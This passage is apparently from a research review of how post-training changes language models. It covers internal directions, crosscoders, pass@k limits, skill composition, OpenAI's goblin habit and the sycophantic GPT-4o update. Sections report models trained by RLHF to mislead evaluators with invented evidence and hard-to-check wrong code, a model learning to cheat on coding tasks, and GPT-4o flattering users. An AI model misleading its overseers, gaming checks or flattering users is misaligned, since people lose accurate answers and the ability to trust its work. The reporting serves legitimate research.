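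Truthfulness carried over more completely. The direction given by the average difference between a model's hidden states for true and false statements was very similar in all three Llama versions. A probe trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's hidden states about as well as a probe trained on the Instruct model itself, with a gap of less than four points on each of six datasets. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's hidden state changed the Instruct model's verdicts as effectively as adding the Instruct model's own direction.

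The base model's refusal direction, by contrast, had little effect on the Instruct model. Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from each model's hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, then added it while a model answered harmless ones. The Instruct model normally refused none of these. It refused all of them with its own direction added, 98% with the Tülu SFT model's, and 8% with the base model's.

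That last figure matters because two organisations tuned the same base model separately, on different data, and the direction from one tuned model still worked in the other. The SFT model had not been through preference tuning, yet it refused 99% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the base model. SFT can therefore produce the clearest internal change in this study without RLHF.

Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which a tuned model's refusal direction made the base model refuse as well. The base model must therefore already be able to turn that direction into a refusal. Tuning seems to have added the link from a harmful request to the direction.

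To study confidence, they examined "entropy neurons", which make a model's predictions more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties. These neurons therefore don't explain why tuned models are so much more confident in their own text, and the cause remains unknown.

### The same scale with a narrower range

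A model can also keep a direction but use less of it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) studied partisan orientation in the base and Instruct versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Meta had tuned the Instruct version with several rounds of SFT and DPO, without reinforcement learning. A probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress found a direction in the Instruct model's hidden state that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam then gave both models the openings of 84 sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", and measured where each hidden state fell along this direction.

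The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 (standard deviation 0.235), and the Instruct model's from −0.01 to 0.39 (standard deviation 0.07). The base model's texts also varied more. They described Medicare for All as a disaster and abortion access as a right, as if continuing articles by opposing campaigners. The Instruct model's texts described the policy and listed arguments on both sides.

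Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. She identified five features that respond to recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden or calls for progressive laws. They were active on a few of the sentences in the base model and on none in the Instruct model. The Instruct model also used fewer features overall, 244 compared with the base model's 706.

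One feature contributed the most to the Instruct model's score on 83 of the 84 sentences. The tweets that activate it most strongly cover many topics but share numbered items, lettered sub-points, citations and a formal tone. Because Republicans wrote most of those tweets, Tam treats the feature as a reason to distrust the slightly Republican average of the scores. The result also suggests that the tuned network has an internal signal for structured, formal writing that is active for almost any question. Suppressing the feature and counting the lists and headings in the answers would test whether the signal produces the structure.

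Some of the narrowing may come from how the prompts were formatted. The base model completes Tam's sentences, while the Instruct model often starts a new one, as it would after a message in chat format. If every prompt to the Instruct model ended with the same formatting tokens, its hidden states there would be more alike for that reason alone. Tam also took the direction from the Instruct model, and acknowledges that interpreting the base model's scores as partisan would require a separate probe. Du and colleagues' comparison of truthfulness is stronger in this respect because they found the direction in each model separately.

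Tam also pushed the hidden state of both models along individual political features. The base model's text about diversity programmes turned scornful or enthusiastic, depending on the feature, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. She concludes that tuning cut the causal path from partisan representations to the text. "Weakened" would be more accurate than "cut", because an earlier study that she builds on changed the Instruct model's stance by pushing it along the whole partisan direction. With that correction, her results fit the reweighting view well, since the base model writes in many political voices and tuning has made a neutral one the default.

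*The Persona Selection Model* would describe this as choosing a character, and there is some evidence that a network represents such a choice quite simply. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, links the default Assistant persona to a single direction in activation space. The direction appears to encode traits of the Assistant and of the kinds of characters it draws on. Some prompts and some ordinary conversations move a model away from the Assistant end. If tuning mainly sets a model's position along an existing direction, many habits could change together without any of them being new. This would count as reweighting only if the direction already existed in the base model and arranged characters there in much the same way.

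### Features found only in chat models

A tool fitted only to the base model can miss what tuning added. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary of features for both models at once. For a text x, it approximates the two models' hidden states as

$$h^{\mathrm{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad h^{\mathrm{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

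leaving out a constant for each model. Here f_j(x) says how active feature j is, and each model has its own direction d_j for that feature. If the direction for the base model shrinks to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that features identified as unique to a chat model often are not. They applied the standard crosscoder method to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and its chat version and found 3,176 apparently chat-only features. The method penalises large directions, so it can set a feature to zero in the base model when the feature is only weaker there. It can also describe one concept with a single feature in the chat model and with a combination of other features in the base model. To detect these errors, they measured how much of each model's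 hidden state a supposedly chat-only feature could explain. Most of the 3,176 features were affected by one of the two problems.

They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and does not penalise the size of the directions. The earlier result alone would have been good evidence for reweighting, but this version found more features that were truly specific to the chat model. Some respond to false information or to personal questions, and several respond to different reasons for refusing. These features also account for part of the difference between the two models' predictions, so they affect what the chat model writes.

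This is the best internal evidence that post-training builds something new, though not all of it bears on how a model answers. Some of the features respond to chat-format markers, which pretraining gives a model little incentive to learn. The crosscoder also covers only one middle layer, so the base model might represent the same concept in another layer. And the comparison covers all of Gemma's post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

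Most of the features that Minder and colleagues name concern the model's situation, such as whether a user has said something false or asked about the model itself. A refusal feature can determine what kind of answer the model gives, while most of the wording might come from patterns already in the base model. None of the named features represents the outline of a long answer. Tam's formatting feature comes closer, but her dictionary wasn't built to compare the base and tuned models, so it can't show whether tuning created the feature or only made it activate more often.

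## Whether a tuned model can do what its base model could not

A chat model can have features that its base model lacks and still solve the same problems. To find out whether tuning adds a capability, researchers have to give both models the same tasks and the same number of attempts. Few studies do this for preference tuning. Most published scores come from one attempt per question, so a gain could reflect a new skill or greater reliability.

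### Benchmark scores

The early reports disagreed. InstructGPT did worse than its base model on reading comprehension and translation. In the same year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that RLHF improved Anthropic's models on almost all evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported nearly equal exam scores before and after RLHF. All three results could be true if RLHF has modest effects that help or hurt depending on the model and the test. The exam scores are evidence against RLHF adding much knowledge, but they don't rule out new skills that exams don't test.

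Results for more recent models are also mixed. For example, DPO raised Tülu 3's exam score but lowered its score in competition mathematics. *Olmo 3* reports an experiment on whether a preference stage still matters when RLVR follows it. The developers ran the final reinforcement learning on two versions of the reasoning model, one trained with SFT only and one with SFT and DPO.

The DPO version did better overall, and the SFT version did not overtake it on any evaluation. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers that RLVR did not improve, the DPO version kept its lead. On Omega, a set of mathematics problems that RLVR targeted directly, the two finished about level. On the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, the SFT version nearly caught up. So on tasks with checkable answers, RLVR could also provide much of the early gain that came from DPO. Hardly any of the preference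 pairs came from people, so this is evidence more about DPO as a method than about human feedback.

### A skill that nobody asked for

RLHF might also teach a model things that no benchmark measures. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at getting people to accept wrong answers.

The study used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program for a hard exercise. The study trained 7-billion-parameter models by SFT on example answers and then applied PPO. For the question-answering task, it tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

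The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the second task. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its exercise. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Because it was not learned from human judgements, only the experiments on questions used RLHF in the strict sense.

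The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 computing and engineering students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know which model had produced an output and earned more if they judged correctly. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
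|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Each question had only two options, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. In the first experiment, the evaluators did worse than that after RLHF. The figures also imply that they accepted fewer of the model's correct answers, since approval rose by only 6 points while errors rose by more than 15. So the model did not become more persuasive in every case.

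When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward based on evaluators' approval, the training mainly raised that approval. When they used the same algorithm to reward correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. The algorithm could therefore improve these models at the task.

The initial models could already mislead people. Evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of their wrong outputs. If each new attempt had the same independent chance of convincing someone, the chance that at least one of two would succeed is

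$$1 - (1 - 0.410)^2 = 65.2\%$$

in the first experiment, 71.6% in the second and 50.4% in the third. These figures are all close to the rates after RLHF, so one attempt by the tuned model was worth about two by the initial one. The calculation is rough, because a second attempt helps less if some questions are easy to mislead people about and others are not. It also assumes that someone can pick out the more convincing attempt. Still, a gain of this size doesn't require a new skill.

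The outputs also suggest amplification. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the initial model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. It also contradicted itself, for instance by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. The tuned model was more consistent from beginning to end. This is a change in the coherence of whole answers, though a model that makes fewer mistakes at each step would also contradict itself less.

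The programs are a somewhat better candidate for something new. After tuning, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Training did not use these tests, but programs that pass two simple tests will often pass other simple ones. The tuned model's wrong programs were also more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so their mistakes were harder to find. The reward could not have favoured tangled code directly, because it depended only on a program's output.

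Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest training reward, could separate the two explanations. If the outputs kept this way misled evaluators as often as the tuned model's did, selection among existing outputs would be enough to explain the effect.

### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Most experiments on new capabilities use RLVR, which involves no human preferences, so their results apply to RLHF only by analogy. The analogy is closest for limits that come from sampling, since RLVR and PPO-based RLHF both train a model on its own answers. It is weaker for anything that depends on the reward, because the model can exploit errors in a reward model that a correct checker wouldn't have.

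The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. For a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries,

$$\text{pass@}256 = 1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 92\%$$

In practice nobody knows the true rate for a problem. Researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible selections of k answers would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

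If one of four sampled answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%. The overall score is the average pass@2 over all problems. It can be much lower than the pass@2 calculated from the average success rate, because a model may solve some problems easily and others never.

### Base models that overtake their tuned versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The tuned models were well ahead with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its tuned version at 128 attempts.

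In one experiment, they followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through training on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | Test problems, 1 try | Test problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

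The first 150 training steps more than doubled the success rate with one attempt but barely changed it with 256 attempts. Over the next 300 steps, the success rate on new problems rose only about 3 points with one attempt and fell more than 4 points with 256. Even at the end, the tuned model solved 28% of the test problems in one attempt, while the base model solved 69% in 256 attempts, so training had made the model reliable on only some of the problems the base model could solve.

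The tuned models also solved almost no problems that the untuned ones had missed. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 in at least one attempt, and its tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the tuned model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 19 of those and four more.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the tuned model's lines of reasoning were already in the base model's distribution. They found that a base model assigned the tuned model's solutions about as much probability as its own most typical ones. The test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from the tuned model for each. The result would also look the same if the tuned model used familiar steps in an unusual order.

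Repetition seems to explain only part of why the tuned models do worse than their base models at large k. When the researchers raised the randomness of a tuned model's sampling until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's, the gap only partly closed. They also added a weak KL penalty to the training, which left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is odd if the penalty preserves variety, as its defenders hold, though the result comes from a single setting of β.

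Distillation, by contrast, produced a Qwen model that beat its base model at every number of attempts, after SFT on long solutions written by DeepSeek's R1. So post-training can expand what a model can solve when it trains on a stronger model's solutions.

### Why unsolved problems teach nothing

Plain RLVR has a blind spot at the problems where a new capability would matter most. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it for GRPO, a common alternative to PPO that samples a group of answers to each problem and compares them with one another. Answer i has the advantage

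$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ_r is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The size and sign of the advantage determine how far training raises or lowers the answer's probability. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the reward changes nothing.

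If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, a group of eight tries has about a 0.08% chance of containing a correct answer. On average, it would take about 1,250 such groups to get one success in training.

The analogy with RLHF fails here because a reward model gives different scores to different wrong answers, so RLHF can always learn something from a group of them. It may learn to produce the most convincing wrong answer, as in the experiments on misleading people.

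Cai and colleagues tried to get around the blind spot with a curriculum. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model by SFT on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning. They did this three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average over three mathematics tests, plain RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8.

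The results behind the first average differ widely between models. Plain RLVR raised pass@256 on all three tests for Qwen3 and lowered it on all three for Llama 3.1, so it does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. With the curriculum, 226 of the 538 problems that the original models had failed became solvable, while 38 that they had solved became unsolvable.

The gain is partly distillation because of the teacher's solutions. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model trained to reason solved only 15% of the problems in one test on the first attempt, while an ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model solved 50%. Answers may have hit a length limit or been in a format the checker did not recognise, so some of the improvement could be better formatting.

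### Known skills in new combinations

A model could also gain a capability by combining skills it already has. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial functions that transform strings of letters, so that pretraining data would not contain the answers. Suppose that f reverses a string and g doubles every letter. A model that knows both should turn "abc" into "cba" when asked for f and "aabbcc" when asked for g, but it may fail when asked for g(f("abc")), which is "ccbbaa".

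After reinforcement learning on some combinations of functions, the model could work out combinations it had not seen, including those of more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

In a blog post, Yuan and colleagues add that the training tasks had to require composition. When they used reinforcement learning on single functions only, the model mastered the functions but still could not combine them. They also argue that the pass@k evidence against new skills holds only on tasks where the base model already does well, because a tuned model can add little if the base model solves most problems within 256 attempts.

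The need for combined tasks explains an apparent contradiction with *OMEGA* (2025), the study that introduced the Omega problems. Its models learned pairs of mathematical skills by reinforcement learning and often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. The training had excluded every problem of that kind. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on individual skills was not enough for combined tasks, whereas practice on combined tasks improved the individual skills as well.

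There is at least one exception. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained on six separate families of programming exercises could combine what it had learned on tasks where it had previously scored near zero. The study attributes this to programs being easy to combine, since one can join two working modules, whereas a mathematical proof may need a new idea to connect its parts.

Training on combinations can also improve performance substantially without adding a capability. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems that chained two ordinary ones together, then tested them on chains of three. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems. But a model that succeeds 40% of the time can already do the task, so this is a gain in reliability.

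The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and represents each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult even when the models could solve other trees that were at least as deep. The models also solved puzzles with tree shapes not seen in training, which suggests that they were reusing parts of solutions and not just writing longer ones.

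### Combining, extending and inventing

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives perhaps the clearest example of a model gaining a capability that was practically absent before reinforcement learning. The model solves problems in a small artificial grammar by applying rewriting rules, and it writes out every step. The researchers controlled the pretraining, so they knew what the model had seen. The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

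The study bases an objection to the work of Yuan and colleagues on the same control. Their model came from ordinary pretraining and might have learned ways of combining functions there.

In the grammar study, reinforcement learning first made single rules more reliable, then combined them into shorter procedures. Greater reliability alone can let a model solve problems that were practically impossible for it before, because the gains at each step multiply over a long solution. The shorter procedures are better evidence of something new, although the study describes them as built from weak components that the base model already had.

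The mathematics of the objective left open whether training can move step by step to answers that the original model would never have sampled, but in this grammar training evidently could.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always give a model abilities its base model lacked. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy on string tasks with four functions. With half the token budget, supervised training on combined examples brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. The model needed some correct attempts before it could learn from the reward.

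Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, looked for entirely new methods and found none. They gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems with disguised numbers. Each problem listed a series of operations. Some gave the starting value and asked for the result, and others gave the result and asked for the starting value. One can solve either kind by working forwards through the operations or backwards from the end, but forwards is easier for the first kind and backwards for the second.

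The researchers used SFT to train three copies of the model, one on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a mixture. All three got about 80% of the short problems right. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on longer problems. The copy trained on both methods learned to use the right method for each problem and reached at least 95%. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%. Neither learned the method it was missing, though using it would have earned more reward.

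The models could improve a method, extend it to longer problems and learn when to use it, but they did not invent a new one. OMEGA and *RL Grokking Recipe* also found scores near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution. The models were modest in size and the training runs fairly short, so the results do not establish a limit for much larger models or training runs.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the share of problems of the first kind from 50% to 90%. The share of forward solutions rose to match, because the model used the better method for each problem. So a habit can become much more common simply because it suits the training prompts. The same could happen in preference tuning if most prompts are requests for explanations and raters like those in numbered points.

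### Why the studies disagree

Training length matters, but its effect isn't consistent. In the experiment on competition problems, more steps lowered pass@256. By contrast, Cai and colleagues cite another 2025 study, *ProRL*, for the view that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, success rose abruptly around step 200 of 300, so stopping at step 150 would have suggested that the training taught the model very little.

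The difficulty of the problems has a more predictable effect. Qwen2.5 solved 96% of one set of mathematics problems within 256 attempts, leaving only 4% on which a tuned model could show a new capability. On very hard problems, a model produces no correct answers, so it gets no training signal. New capabilities are easiest to find on problems of intermediate difficulty, which the base model fails but whose parts it can sometimes get right.

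Lucky guesses can make a base model look more capable than it is. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 tries, and 64% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues, who used up to 1,024 attempts, removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could sometimes guess the answer without reasoning. The pattern stayed the same. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. Of six clear cases for each model, the base model had a sound solution to five and the tuned model to four.

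Contamination could have a similar effect, because a base model that has seen a problem in pretraining may recall its answer once in a few hundred tries. This is a reason to prefer artificial tasks. But contamination can't easily explain the programming results, because Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on problems published between August 2024 and January 2025. Guessing is also unlikely to explain those results, since a program has to pass every test.

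The papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. On ordinary mathematics and programming problems, the RLVR runs that Yue and colleagues studied mostly made models produce existing solutions more reliably, though the models lost some rare ones. But reinforcement learning can take a model from no successes in a thousand attempts to regular success on tasks built to require new combinations of known skills.

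### What carries over to human preferences

PPO on human preferences faces the same sampling limit as RLVR. In the arithmetic experiment, reinforcement learning could select only among the methods a model had learned by SFT. If preference tuning works the same way, it probably won't add a structure or method that is missing after SFT.

DPO can exceed this limit when a stronger model writes the preferred answers, and distillation on such answers can expand the range of problems a model solves. It is less clear how much of this benefit carries over to DPO, which learns from the contrast between two answers rather than only imitating the better one.

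The other difference is whether raters can check a solution. If they can, their preferences may guide a model towards new combinations of skills, much as a program that checks solutions would. If they can't, experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that raters' approval will rise faster than the model's correctness.

There is little evidence on whether a tuned model can solve problems its base model could not. Karouzos and colleagues found nearly equal pass@16 scores on school mathematics before and after every stage of Olmo 3's training, but the base model already solved almost all of those problems. A more informative experiment would start with an SFT model that fails all of a thousand attempts at each of a set of combined tasks, tune it on the preferences of people who can check the answers, and count how many of the tasks it then solves.

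## Rewarded habits that spread to other situations

If a reward favours a habit only in conversations with a certain instruction, then under the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, the habit becomes more common in those conversations and its frequency elsewhere stays the same. But real training changes weights that all prompts share, so the habit may also spread to other conversations. If it does, training seems to have changed how the model writes in general, whereas a habit that appears only where it was rewarded looks like a local adjustment.

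The spread of a rewarded habit to prompts outside the tuning data is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning only filters answers to the kinds of prompt it covers. But the habit isn't necessarily new, because training could make an old habit more common everywhere.

### Goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked the company to include them in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

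The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) told the model to be a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

A playful prompt might bring out creature metaphors without any special training, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It compared answers to the same training task that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. A reward unaffected by these words would have done so in about half. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, or whether the reward was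 based on people's judgements.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without it. In symbols, with x standing for a prompt of either kind,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(\text{goblin} \mid x) \approx c \cdot \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\text{goblin} \mid x)$$

where c is nearly the same in both cases. Suppose that 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of ordinary answers mention goblins at the start, and that c is 10. The shares become 10% and 0.1%. The habit has spread, but Nerdy answers still contain a hundred times as many goblins as the others, so spread and concentration can go together. Multiplying an existing probability by a constant is also reweighting in its plainest form, except that it happened where no reward asked for it.

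### How reused outputs feed a habit back

OpenAI describes another way the habit could grow. The reward makes a tic more frequent in the model's training outputs. Developers reuse some of those outputs as SFT examples, and the next model learns the tic by imitation before it receives any reward. GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. The investigators also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

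Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much of the data it supplies. Let r₀ be the tic's original frequency and r_n its frequency in the nth model. Suppose that reinforcement learning multiplies the frequency by m, that a share h of the next model's SFT examples comes from the resulting outputs, that the other examples contain the tic at its original rate, and that the next model copies the average. Then

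$$r_{n+1} = h\,m\,r_n + (1-h)\,r_0$$

If h is 0.5 and m is 1.5, the habit's frequency levels off at twice its original value. If m is 3 instead, the frequency reaches 2, 3.5 and 5.75 times its original value over three models and keeps growing. The threshold for continued growth is hm = 1, so a modest reward can make a habit keep growing if developers reuse enough of the outputs.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had started training it before anyone found the cause. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, never to mention such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as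 quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

The loop makes GPT-5.5 a weaker example of spread than it seems. If the reused examples kept the answers but dropped the Nerdy prompt, the model learned to mention goblins in ordinary conversation directly from SFT, and the habit didn't have to generalise. OpenAI doesn't say whether the examples kept the prompt. The parallel rise during training, with and without the prompt, is better evidence of spread.

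### How far to trust the explanation

The account comes from OpenAI, which trained the models, and it gives relative increases rather than the share of answers that mentioned a goblin. OpenAI also does not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward while keeping everything else the same. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records that Arena reported a similar rise across GPT models in its own traffic, which gives some outside support for the trend but not for its proposed cause.

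The post's author doubted that RLHF was responsible, because an hour of simple tests produced few goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When five GPT models were each asked ten times what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins. But a request for an animal doesn't call for a metaphor, and a habit that appears in one answer out of a hundred will usually not show up in ten. The tests suggest that the model had learned to use a figure of speech in certain kinds of prose, not to favor the word in general.

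Readers commenting on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* pointed out that "gremlin" is an old term for a mysterious technical fault and that programmers' slang has long been full of fantasy creatures. A base model's training data would have included both the words and this way of using them. The goblins are therefore a good example of a habit that spread to other situations, but the habit is unlikely to be new.

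### A goblin experiment

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately trained a similar habit into two small post-trained models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used SFT on answers that mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt for every example in a run, then tested the model with other prompts.

How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with it and 50.5% of answers with other prompts. But when the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the two rates differed by 61.9 points in one experiment, so the habit was largely limited to the training prompt.

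This appears to contradict OpenAI's explanation, but the order of training may reconcile the two. Zhao and colleagues trained some models on goblins first with no system prompt, then again with one of three system prompts. The table gives the average share of answers that mention goblins.

| Training | With the later system prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
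| Later system prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both, in that order | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Once a model had the habit in its default style, further training in a special style strengthened the habit everywhere. OpenAI's models could have acquired the habit in their default style from reused outputs, if some of those outputs appeared without the Nerdy prompt. The training method may also matter. In a reinforcement learning experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3 learned to cheat on coding tasks while prompted to act as an expert programmer. It cheated in 49.8% of answers with that prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to cheat.

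Zhao and colleagues also looked for what determines how far a habit spreads. For each of 15 system prompts, they averaged the model's hidden states over 10,000 web texts and measured the distance from the average without a system prompt. They then trained 120 models on four habits. The greater a prompt's distance, the more the habits learned with it stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 and 0.59 for Llama.

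To find which parts of the input the habits depended on, researchers replaced some of a trained model's activations with those from before training. Habits that stayed local depended more on the activations at the system prompt, while habits that spread depended more on those at the few tokens that open the assistant's turn. These tokens are the same in every conversation, so a habit that training links to them will appear wherever the assistant speaks.

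The spread is also fairly easy to prevent. An ordinary KL penalty compares the trained model with the reference model only on the training prompts, so it does not directly penalise changes on other prompts. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changes in what the model writes without a system prompt. For the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant, goblin mentions with other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while mentions with the training prompt rose slightly, to 64.0%. So the model could learn the habit without changing its general style.

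### The flattering GPT-4o

The reward in the goblin case may not have come from people, but in an earlier case some of the reward certainly did. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

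OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update had combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights of the different rewards.

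A small example shows how much such a shift can do. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted sum,

$$r = w_{\mathrm{p}}\, r_{\mathrm{p}} + w_{\mathrm{u}}\, r_{\mathrm{u}}$$

with p for the primary signal and u for user feedback. A flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 1 point higher on user feedback. With weights of 1 and 0, flattery trails by 0.5 points. At β = 0.1, the optimum divides the reference model's odds of flattery by about 150. With weights of 0.7 and 0.5, flattery leads by 0.15 points and the optimum multiplies those odds by about 4.5. The same two answers are available before and after, but the usual one has changed.

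OpenAI's wording fits this picture, since a signal can hold a tendency in check only if the tendency already exists. The episode is weaker evidence that the habit spread to new situations, because users rate all kinds of conversation and the new reward may have favoured agreement in most of them. In a cleaner example, Zhao and colleagues trained models on 1,000 exchanges in which a user proposed the correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the assistant praised and confirmed it. When the user's answer was wrong, models trained with one of the three system prompts confirmed it an average of 67.1% of the time with that prompt and 46.1% with others. The models may have made some of these errors before this training, but the examples showed agreement only with correct answers.

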